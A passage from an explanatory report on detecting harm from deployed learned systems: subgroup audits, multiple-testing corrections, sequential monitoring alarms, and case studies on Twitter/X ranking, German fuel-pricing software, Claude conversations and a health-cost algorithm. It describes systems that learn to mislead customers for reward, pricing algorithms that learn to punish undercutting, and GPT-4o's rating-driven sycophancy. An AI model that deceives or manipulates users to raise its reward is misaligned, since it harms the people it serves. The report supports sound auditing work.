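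$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

customers, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. For a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With rates of 2.18 and 1 per cent, $n$ is about 1,760. And if she did detect the rise, it would look like a slight deterioration for everybody.

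If she already suspects that apologising matters, she can compare 60 per cent with 1 per cent. The formula then gives 6, but it is unreliable for such small samples. An exact calculation shows that about ten customers from each version are enough, with 79 per cent power. She would have to create accounts that apologise, because she would need to recruit about 500 people at random to find ten who apologise.

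### The cost of testing many groups

An auditor who doesn't know which trait the harmed customers share could split customers by every recorded attribute and test each group. But *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a software toolkit that searches for the most affected subgroup, notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the number of people in each shrinks.

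Testing many groups also produces false findings. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) audited language models using 10,000 invented Indian personas and tested 738 subgroups. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 37 of these even if the model treated everyone alike. To find harm that arises only from a combination of attributes, the audit compared the treatment of each subgroup with the sum of its attributes' separate effects. This test flagged an average of 3.0 per cent of subgroups across 13 open models. A simpler method based on single attributes flagged 7.1 per cent, or 52 subgroups per model, only about nine of which the first test also flagged. But the audit's test can miss the customers who fare worst. If apologising and having an annual plan each make the misleading page more likely, customers with both traits are the most likely to see it. When the two effects merely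 add up, the test would correctly find no extra effect from the combination and would not flag these customers.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 738 groups, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/738, or about 0.00007, which keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5 per cent. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as much. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/738, the second with 0.05/737 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

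The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It finds the last result in the ranking, at position $k$, whose p-value is at most $0.05k/738$, and accepts every result up to that point. This limits the expected share of findings that are false to 5 per cent, which suits a first search whose results someone will check. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and tests on overlapping groups of customers may not meet that condition.

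All these corrections reduce power. A test with 80 per cent power at the ordinary threshold has only about 12 per cent at the Bonferroni threshold for 738 groups. Restoring 80 per cent power takes about three times as many customers per group as the uncorrected test needs. For a million groups it takes about five times as many, so the required sample per group grows slowly with the number of groups. Small groups are often a bigger problem than the correction.

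*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the group size below which even the most extreme disparity wouldn't count as evidence. For example, if half of all customers see the telephone page, a group of four who all see it isn't enough evidence of a disparity, because that happens by chance one time in 16. A group of five would pass a one-sided 5 per cent test, but a Bonferroni correction for 738 groups raises the minimum to 14. An auditor who finds no significant disparity in a small group therefore can't conclude that the company treats it well. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own measure, which counts only the part of a disparity that chance can't explain, so a real disparity in a small group can score zero.

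The auditor can avoid collecting much of the extra data by searching her existing records as freely as she likes, picking the most suspicious group, and then testing only that group on new accounts. She doesn't have to correct this second test for the hundreds of groups she looked at first. If the group she picked is apologetic customers, about ten new accounts from each version are enough.

### Auditing overlapping subgroups

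*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) studies how to search a very large collection of overlapping groups. It starts from a model that looks fair on each attribute separately. Suppose half the customers are old and half young, and half of each age group pay monthly and half annually. The model shows the telephone page only to old customers who pay monthly and young customers who pay annually. Half of each age group and half of each payment group see the page, but every old monthly payer sees it and no young monthly payer does.

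Their definition covers every group $g$ in a chosen collection. Let $\alpha(g)$ be the group's share of the population and $\beta(g)$ the gap between its rate of some decision and the overall rate. A model is fair, with tolerance $\gamma$, if

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g)\le\gamma$$

for every group. A second version compares false positives, such as the rate at which a program wrongly predicts that an inmate will reoffend.

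Multiplying by group size gives small groups little weight. The apologetic customers score $0.02\times(0.60-0.0218)$, or 0.0116. A group containing half of all customers would get the same score with a gap of only 2.3 percentage points. A 2 per cent group can never score above 0.02, however badly the model treats it. Kearns and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups, and that without some limit on the groups, anyone could call any imperfect model unfair to exactly the people it got wrong. These are good statistical reasons, but the weighting makes the definition a weak safeguard against exploitation of a few people.

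Checking the definition is a learning problem. The auditor lists each person's attributes and the decision they received, then searches for a rule that predicts the decision from the attributes. If half of all customers see the telephone page and some rule predicts who sees it with accuracy $\tfrac12+\gamma$, then either the group the rule picks out or everyone outside it has a weighted gap of at least $\gamma/2$. Conversely, a group with a weighted gap of $\gamma$ yields a rule with accuracy at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$.

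This task is called weak agnostic learning. It means finding a rule that beats chance whenever some rule beats chance by a large enough margin, without assuming that any rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can always do this, even for groups as simple as "over seventy and on the annual plan and has written to the help desk". But ordinary methods such as logistic regression often work on real data, so Kearns and colleagues suggest using them for auditing. A group found this way can be checked directly, but a failed search is weaker evidence because the method may have missed a group.

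Their practical algorithm also repairs the model through a repeated game. A "learner" chooses the model with the lowest error plus penalties for unfairness. An "auditor" then searches for the group with the largest violation, which adds a penalty for the next round. Each responds to the average of the other's past choices, a procedure known as fictitious play. The game is guaranteed to settle eventually, but there is no guarantee of how soon.

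Kearns and colleagues tried it on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could define groups by weighted combinations of 18 attributes, mostly racial shares and incomes. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from 12 per cent error with a weighted gap of 0.025 to about 21 per cent error with no gap that the auditor could find. By comparison, always predicting low crime gives about 30 per cent error. The researchers measured all this on the training records, so the experiment doesn't show whether the groups would reappear in new data. A weighted sum of 18 attributes may also be hard to describe to a regulator or to the people in the group.

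### Choosing each query in light of the last

An auditor who can query a system can choose new test inputs during the audit instead of relying on a fixed dataset. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) trained two models to imitate the audited system. Both had to match the answers collected so far, but one made the gap between two groups as large as possible and the other made it as small as possible. They then queried the system with the texts on which the two models disagreed most. Each round of answers narrowed the range of plausible gaps.

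They tested this on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, so that it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones better for comments about some groups than about others. Adaptive querying estimated this gap to within 0.02 after an average of 144 queries, whereas sampling at random within each group took 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. These fell to 148 and 212 with a looser target of 0.05, so the saving is large mainly when the auditor needs a precise estimate.

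This method measures a gap between groups that the auditor has already named. The program in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) also requires the groups in advance, but it shows where within them the disparity is greatest. For a model trained on records of reoffending, it estimated larger racial disparities among people with several previous arrests. An auditor who knew only that age affected a system's decisions could use such a method to find that it did so mostly for customers who had written to the help desk.

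An auditor can also look for the worst outcomes first and then identify who suffers them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that engineers use to study rare failures. For the cancellation page, the auditor could measure severity by minutes on hold. She would generate accounts from a fixed random recipe, keep the 10 per cent with the longest waits, and make variations on them with waits at least as long. Then she would keep the worst 10 per cent of those, and so on. If, after two such steps, 30 per cent of accounts wait more than an hour, the estimated probability of such a wait under her recipe is $0.1\times0.1\times0.3$, or 0.3 per cent.

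An ordinary search for bad cases can't give that probability. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates for 10 open models and two commercial ones, with as few as 200 queries. However, they studied excessively long and repetitive answers, which use extra computing time but don't necessarily harm anyone. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs degrees of severity, because an auditor who records only whether the misleading page appeared can't identify the worst tenth of cases.

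In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of test queries instead of searching for rare failures. They estimate each query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't yet produced it, and extend the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. In one set of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such a forecast could warn a company that a small trial has missed a rare harm, provided that the trial's users resemble its later customers.

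For chatbots, an auditor can also start from vulnerabilities that clinicians already know. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) varied both the vulnerability and the intent of simulated users, and found that risk depended on the combination of the two and on the chatbot. Effects on X also depended on the persona, and largely cancelled out in the average. Testing one trait at a time can therefore miss the users a system treats worst.

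### When nobody has recorded the trait

All these searches cover only recorded attributes. A company may not have recorded which customers are depressed or easily flustered, and privacy law may forbid an auditor to collect that information. Starting with the highest-scoring strategies requires no list of traits, but is possible only with access to the company's list of strategies.

Auditors usually use a proxy when they can't identify the affected users, and even a poor one can help a great deal. Suppose the auditor can't identify apologetic customers but guesses that people who write very long messages tend to apologise. If only a quarter of those people are apologetic customers, the page misleads $0.25\times0.60+0.75\times0.01$, or 15.75 per cent, of them. Distinguishing that rate from 1 per cent takes about 50 customers from each version, instead of 1,760. The rate would badly understate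 the harm to apologetic customers, though, and the auditor had to guess that long messages were worth trying.

Clustering requires less guesswork. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a program that the agency DUO used to flag students who might be receiving grants they weren't entitled to. The researchers lacked data on protected attributes, so they used software that clusters people by their recorded features and compares how often the program flags each cluster. Someone still has to work out who is in a suspicious cluster. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this for medical software by using existing patient data to describe the groups it discovers. It also notes that discovery methods are hard to evaluate, because real data don't come with a list of the correct groups.

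Volunteers who share their account histories and answer a questionnaire can supply information the company doesn't record. A thousand representative volunteers would include about 20 apologetic customers. The page would mislead 12 of them and about 10 of the other 980. The auditor could then look for what these 22 people have in common. But people who struggle with a cancellation page may be less likely to install an auditor's software.

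Complaints can reverse the dilution in the same way. Apologetic customers are 2 per cent of all customers but 55 per cent of those the page misleads. Even if they were only a tenth as likely to complain as other misled customers, they would make up 11 per cent of the complaints.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test of whether each group's share of complaints exceeds its share of users by more than a factor $\beta$. A high share of complaints is evidence of greater harm only if groups don't differ too much in how readily they complain. If a group exceeds the threshold and files at most $b$ times as many reports per harmful incident as the population does, its risk is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. For example, if a group has 1.75 times its expected share of complaints and $b$ is 1.25, its risk is at least 1.4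 times the average.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, using a Bonferroni correction. They found that this correction adds only modestly to the number of reports needed when reports arrive one at a time. With $\beta=2$, one version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports. Researchers had already established that young men were at higher risk, so the test found the right group. But Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for and had records of the affected people's age and sex.

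Complaints would be less useful for finding harm from the "Finish" button, because customers who believe they have cancelled have no reason to complain until they notice the next charge, and some never notice it. The auditor can also read complaints for user traits that no database contains. If many complaints begin with an apology, she can open twenty accounts, apologise from ten of them, and see which page each account gets.

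## Monitoring outcomes after release

Customers who think the "Finish" button has cancelled their subscription may never complain, but the company's records show that they asked to leave, paid for another month and didn't log in again. A monitor counts such customers for as long as the system runs. Whether or not the law requires it, the company can do this most easily because it has the records. Outsiders can sometimes do it by recruiting users and measuring outcomes themselves.

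### Building a monitor

The monitor needs to track an outcome that the model isn't trained to improve. The number of accounts still open on day 30 can't serve as a warning, because the model is trained to increase it. OpenAI made a similar mistake before the GPT-4o update, when it relied partly on user ratings that the training had also rewarded. It would be better to measure regret by asking a random sample of customers, two months after each request, whether they had meant to keep paying. A lender could count borrowers who fall behind on other debts or complain, and a social network could ask its users how well they sleep.

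Many people ignore surveys, so the company also wants a rule it can apply to every record. Suppose it counts a customer as harmed if she asks to cancel, pays again anyway and doesn't use the service in the next 30 days. The rule will misclassify a few people, such as a customer who changed her mind and then went on holiday. The company therefore checks whether the count is higher than it would be without the model.

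To find out whether the model harms customers, the company needs a comparison group that the model doesn't treat. It picks some customers at random when they sign up and always shows them the plain button. If 1 per cent of them count as harmed, that is the rate to expect without the model. The company also has to keep the outcome out of training, because a model rewarded for a low complaint rate could lower it by sending likely complainers to a page without a complaint form.

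The company should decide what an alarm will trigger before it switches on the monitor. When harm raises the model's score, the alarm will probably sound while retention figures look excellent, and managers will have a good reason to wait for more data. A written rule might require that everyone get the plain button within a day, that staff telephone fifty of the harmed customers, and that the model stay off until somebody has explained the rise.

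### An alarm for a doubled harm rate

Suppose the company accepts a harm rate of 1 per cent but wants to know if the rate reaches 2 per cent. It keeps a running score $M$, which has nothing to do with the model's own score and starts at 1. Whenever a customer's outcome becomes known, the company multiplies $M$ by

$$\frac{0.02}{0.01}=2 \ \text{ if she was harmed,}\qquad \frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx 0.99 \ \text{ if she wasn't.}$$

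Each customer's outcome multiplies $M$ by the probability of that outcome at a 2 per cent harm rate, divided by its probability at 1 per cent. The alarm sounds when $M$ reaches 20. Each harmed customer doubles $M$, so five in a row would trigger the alarm from a starting value of 1, since $2^5=32$. It takes only about 68 unharmed customers to undo one doubling.

If the true rate is 1 per cent, the average factor is $0.01\times2+0.99\times\frac{0.98}{0.99}=1$. So $M$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. If more than one such gambler in 20 reached £20 and stopped there, gamblers would end up with more than £1 on average, which fair games don't allow. The chance that $M$ ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent (Ville's inequality), however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks $M$.

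If the true rate is 2 per cent, each customer raises the logarithm of $M$ by an average of

$$0.02\ln 2+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx0.0039.$$

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the alarm sounds after roughly 765 customers. (The average is nearer 830, because the last harmed customer usually raises $M$ somewhat above 20.) About 15 of the 765 count as harmed, perhaps half of them because of the model. A rate of 5 per cent would set off the alarm after about 120 customers, but a rate of 1.5 per cent would take about 7,500. Below 1.44 per cent, $M$ tends to shrink, and the alarm will probably never sound. Choosing 2 per cent therefore also means deciding how much extra harm to overlook.

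An ordinary significance test lacks this guarantee. Its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent if the analyst checks the data once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, but each further check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent, and it approaches certainty if the checks never stop. This happens because the test compares the excess of harmed customers with a fixed multiple of $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of customers so far, and chance fluctuations eventually exceed any such multiple. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use for complaints avoids this problem with a threshold that grows slightly faster than $\sqrt n$.

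The running score $M$ falls while a system behaves well, which makes it slower to detect a later rise in harm. After 10,000 customers at a 1 per cent harm rate, $M$ will typically be far below a billionth. If the rate then doubled, it would take about 8,700 more customers to trigger the alarm. The subscription company can avoid this by resetting $M$ to 1 each time it retrains the model, but every restart brings a new 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. To limit the total chance to 5 per cent over a year of monthly versions, it has to raise the threshold from 20 to 240. A doubled rate then takes about 1,400 customers to detect.

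The rule also assumes that the normal rate is 1 per cent. If more people forget about their subscriptions in August, the alarm may sound whatever the model does. A safer rule uses the comparison group directly. Suppose a random half of customers get the plain button. If the model does no harm, a harmed customer is equally likely to come from either half. If the model doubles the rate, two thirds of harmed customers come from its half. So the company multiplies $M$ by $\frac{2/3}{1/2}=\frac43$ for each harmed customer in the model's half, by $\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac23$ for each one in the other half, and ignores everyone else. A seasonal rise affects both halves alike. But this rule needs about 3,500 customers to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, or about 10,600 if only a tenth of customers get the plain button and the company adjusts the factors to match.

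Delay is harder to avoid. The company can't tell whether a customer counts as harmed until perhaps 60 days after her request. With 5,000 requests a month, 765 customers arrive in about five days, but the alarm comes two months later, after another 10,000 people have used the model. Counting everyone as unharmed in the meantime would only lower $M$. The usual remedy is to run a second alarm on an early sign, such as minutes on hold, after checking in old records how well that sign predicts the later outcome.

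### Twitter's ranking and what users say they want

Researchers outside a company can't assign its customers to groups, but some platforms offer an alternative to the learned system that researchers can use for comparison. Twitter users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets, and one that showed the newest tweets first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two feeds in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, publishing their hypotheses in advance.

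In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed and shuffled the two sets together. Participants rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The results below are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings typically varied in the newest-first feed.

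Compared with a newest-first feed, Twitter's ranking algorithm selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (0.24). Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after seeing them (0.17). Twitter had already found in its own experiments that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants wanted the political tweets selected by the algorithm less than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.

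Across all tweets, however, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06. If Twitter had monitored only overall satisfaction, it would have recorded a small improvement. It would have needed to ask about political tweets separately to find the problem, just as the subscription company would need to look separately at customers who apologise.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Adding survey answers to the objective might therefore please users without making the feed much less divisive. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better.

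This is good evidence that people's engagement and their stated wishes differ, but weaker evidence of harm. Feeling worse about one's opponents during a survey may not last. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past most of them. The newest-first feed was also an imperfect baseline, because people follow some accounts only after the algorithm has shown them.

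### A comparison group that the system has already changed

That last problem can hide an effect completely. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid US users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithm beforehand and the rest had not, so the experiment measured the effects of switching it both on and off.

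| Outcome (change in standard deviations) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two results for switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. People who started using it became more engaged and somewhat more conservative in their views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who stopped using it did not move back.

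The accounts people follow help to explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and far fewer by news organisations. Users who had switched to it began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it. This part of the evidence comes from a much smaller group of participants, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

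The experiment is more useful for designing monitors than as evidence of harm, since a change in political opinion isn't a harm in itself and the experiment found no significant effect on well-being. A large earlier study of Facebook and Instagram only switched the algorithm off, and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this result can't show that the algorithm never had an effect. The remedy is to choose the comparison group before its members have used the system. If the subscription company drew its group from existing customers, some of them would already expect a queue and might not bother to press even the plain button.

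The finding of no effect on dislike of the other party applies only to X's own ranking. Gauthier and colleagues mention an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved anti-democratic and hostile posts up or down in X's algorithmic feed, and this did affect how people felt about the other party.

New users placed in a comparison group without the algorithm at sign-up still read posts by people who have learned what it promotes, so the system affects what they see. Comparing whole communities, some with the system and some without, would be better. This is rarely possible for a social network, but comparing local markets can come close.

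### Margins at German petrol stations

Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018 to measure the software's effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

Stations didn't announce that they had adopted the software, so the researchers looked for the week in which each of three measures changed most sharply at each station: the number of daily price changes, their average size, and how fast the station responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

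Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a well-run station might both adopt early and earn more for other reasons. Random assignment would remove this confounding, but nobody had assigned the software at random. The researchers instead used an instrument, which is something that affects a station's margins only by affecting whether it adopts. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper through training and subsidies, however good or bad a particular station's manager is.

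By this method, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9 per cent. Margins did not rise at stations with no competitor in the same postcode, which counts against two other explanations. One is that a brand changed its whole pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason, which would make the instrument invalid. The other is that the software simply predicted demand better. Either would be expected to raise margins at stations with or without rivals.

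The clearest results come from areas with exactly two petrol stations. When only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, average margins did not change. When both did, margins were 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 per cent, higher than where neither had. Prices were 4 cents per litre higher, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Assad and her co-authors estimated the rise in margins at 28 per cent in an earlier working paper, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again found that margins in these areas rise only if both stations adopt.

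The increase did not begin until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Around the same time, each station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, though not a price rise, and the more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This fits the simulations in which pricing programs slowly learned to punish undercutting. A regulator who approved the software after a six-month trial would have missed the increase. A company or regulator should therefore keep the comparison group for longer than the system could plausibly take to learn. The group should consist of whole markets, because a station without the software is still affected if a nearby rival uses it.

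### Conversations with an AI assistant

Harm from a chatbot is often visible only in what people write to it, whereas petrol prices are recorded in a database. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

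Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways in which a conversation with Claude could weaken a user's control over her own life. Claude might encourage a false belief, for instance by confirming her story that the intelligence services are following her. She might let Claude make a moral judgement for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Or she might let Claude take an action that ought to express her own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship. The researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or what she did next.

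A small version of Claude first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as most programming help. A larger version rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. Other software then grouped and summarised the conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

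| Kind of harm | Severe potential | Signs that harm had followed |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements handed over | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions handed over | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Low rates can still affect many people. At the rate found for severe potential to distort beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations.

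These estimates could be too high or too low. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but on a four-level scale that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors alone would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The researchers could also miss harm, because they could find it only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They would have missed the harm to someone who sent the message, lost the relationship and never told Claude.

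To find out whether users object to these harms, Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a harmful judgement or action had followed, and users in those conversations had often expressed regret. Users can't mark down a harm they don't notice, such as the failed bookings that Williams and colleagues' simulated users couldn't see.

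Training a system directly on thumbs-up ratings would therefore seem to encourage this behavior. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people prefer and supplies a reward in training. They used 360 artificial conversations designed to invite harmful replies, and had the model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. The rate of harmful replies changed little as the number of replies to choose from grew. The study therefore gives some evidence that the harm occurs, but not that this reward encouraged it.

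The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't separate these explanations. A developer could do so by giving randomly chosen users a version that leaves personal decisions to the user, then asking them and a comparison group months later how things had turned out. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies can at least repeat the count on their own assistants.

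### Reports from users

Users can also report harm, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a 2025 paper, argues that many reporting systems waste this information by handling each report separately, so a report has little effect beyond its own case. The subscription company's complaints team could refund every customer who writes in about the "Finish" button and still miss a pattern across the letters, such as how many begin with an apology.

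The test by Dai and colleagues, which flagged young men in the vaccine reports, combines complaints to find groups that file more than their share. It works much like the alarm for a doubled harm rate. One version keeps a running score for each group that rises when a report comes from that group and falls when a report comes from anyone else. The test adjusts how strongly each report counts as reports arrive, so nobody has to guess the size of the problem in advance. A Bonferroni correction for 50 groups raises the threshold from 20 to 1,000, but the logarithm of 1,000 is only 2.3 times that of 20.

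Some people complain much more readily than others. Dai and colleagues allow for this by assuming a limit on how much more readily a group reports than the population does. Too few complaints from a group can hide harm to that group but can't cause a false alarm about it.

With stronger assumptions, the test can also give a minimum harm rate. Suppose a group files $\beta$ times its share of reports. Its harmed members report $h$ times as often as the average user, and its unharmed members $f$ times as often. Then

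$$\text{harm rate}\ge\frac{\beta-f}{h-f}.$$

In Dai and colleagues' example, $\beta=1.5$, $h=2$ and $f=1$, so at least half the group has suffered harm. But the answer depends heavily on the guesses for $h$ and $f$. If only harmed customers complain, and 2 per cent of all customers are harmed, then a harmed customer complains 50 times as often as the average one. That makes $h=50$ and $f=0$, and the same formula gives 3 per cent.

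Dai and colleagues simulated complaints about real mortgage decisions to test how much selective reporting matters. Their data covered about 183,000 people who applied to three of the largest US lenders in 2019, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. In the first simulation, these low-debt applicants were the most likely to complain about a refusal. In the second, everyone who was refused a loan complained. In the third, which the researchers considered unlikely, the applicants with the heaviest debts complained most, although their refusals didn't count as harm.

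With the threshold $\beta$ set at 1.2, the test raised its first alarm after an average of 638, 519 and 403 complaints respectively. Misleading complaints thus triggered the alarm sooner, but in each simulation the flagged group had still suffered at least 1.65 times the average rate of harm. A quicker, approximate version was less reliable. With $\beta$ at 1.6 and the most misleading complaints, it flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5 per cent above normal.

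Setting $\beta$ high protects against such mistakes but can make the test very slow. When healthy applicants complained most, raising $\beta$ from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average wait from 638 complaints to more than 16,000. The slower test remains valid when run on the same complaints as the faster one, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low $\beta$ and raising it as reports accumulate. The subscription company could telephone some customers after an alarm at 1.2 and switch the model off after one at 1.8.

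## Tracing a harm to the objective

Suppose the subscription company's alarm sounds because customers who get the model's choice of page pay for unwanted months twice as often as customers who always get the plain button. The company assigned people to the two groups at random, so it knows that something about the model's pages causes the harm, but not what. The cause could be a bug, a manager's override, or a model that has learned that misleading people earns points, and only the last is antisocial objective-pursuit.

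An outside auditor can check whether the conduct stops when it no longer serves the system's objective. With inside access, the auditor can test this more directly by having the company retrain the model on the same records, with the same training method, and change only the reward. The new reward might, for instance, deduct a point when a customer pays for a month she doesn't use. The company should also retrain several times on the old reward, because two training runs rarely produce the same model. If the old reward sends 46 to 53 per cent of customers over seventy to the telephone page, and the new one sends 12 to 18 per cent, the old reward caused most of the difference.

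Retraining can't show whether a harm is a means or a side effect, though, because if the page disappeared, so would the headaches caused by its pale grey type. The auditor still needs to test whether the harm helps the system achieve its objective.

Code is the next best evidence. The training code shows exactly what earns a point, and the code that runs the website would show the manager's override. But the model may never have acted on a reward for delay. Design documents have the same limitation and are less reliable, since engineers may have changed the reward after writing them. Evidence from inside the model could in principle be better than either, because it concerns what this particular model learned, but the methods for getting it are still too unreliable to rank it above the code.

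### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced a harm to the objective of commercial software that US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the software's risk score qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The researchers had the software's inputs, scores and objective, along with medical records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients.

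Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

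The software didn't use race, and it made no obvious mistake in predicting patients' medical costs, the task its makers had set. In the top 5 per cent of scores, black patients' later costs averaged $35,541 and white patients' averaged $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank a black patient below an equally sick white one.

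To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They checked the results on patients held back from training. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
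|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed only in their targets, and the choice of target nearly doubled the share of black patients. The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in black patients than in white patients with the same scores. When it changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. The new target still included cost, so the remaining 16 per cent isn't evidence of a separate cause.

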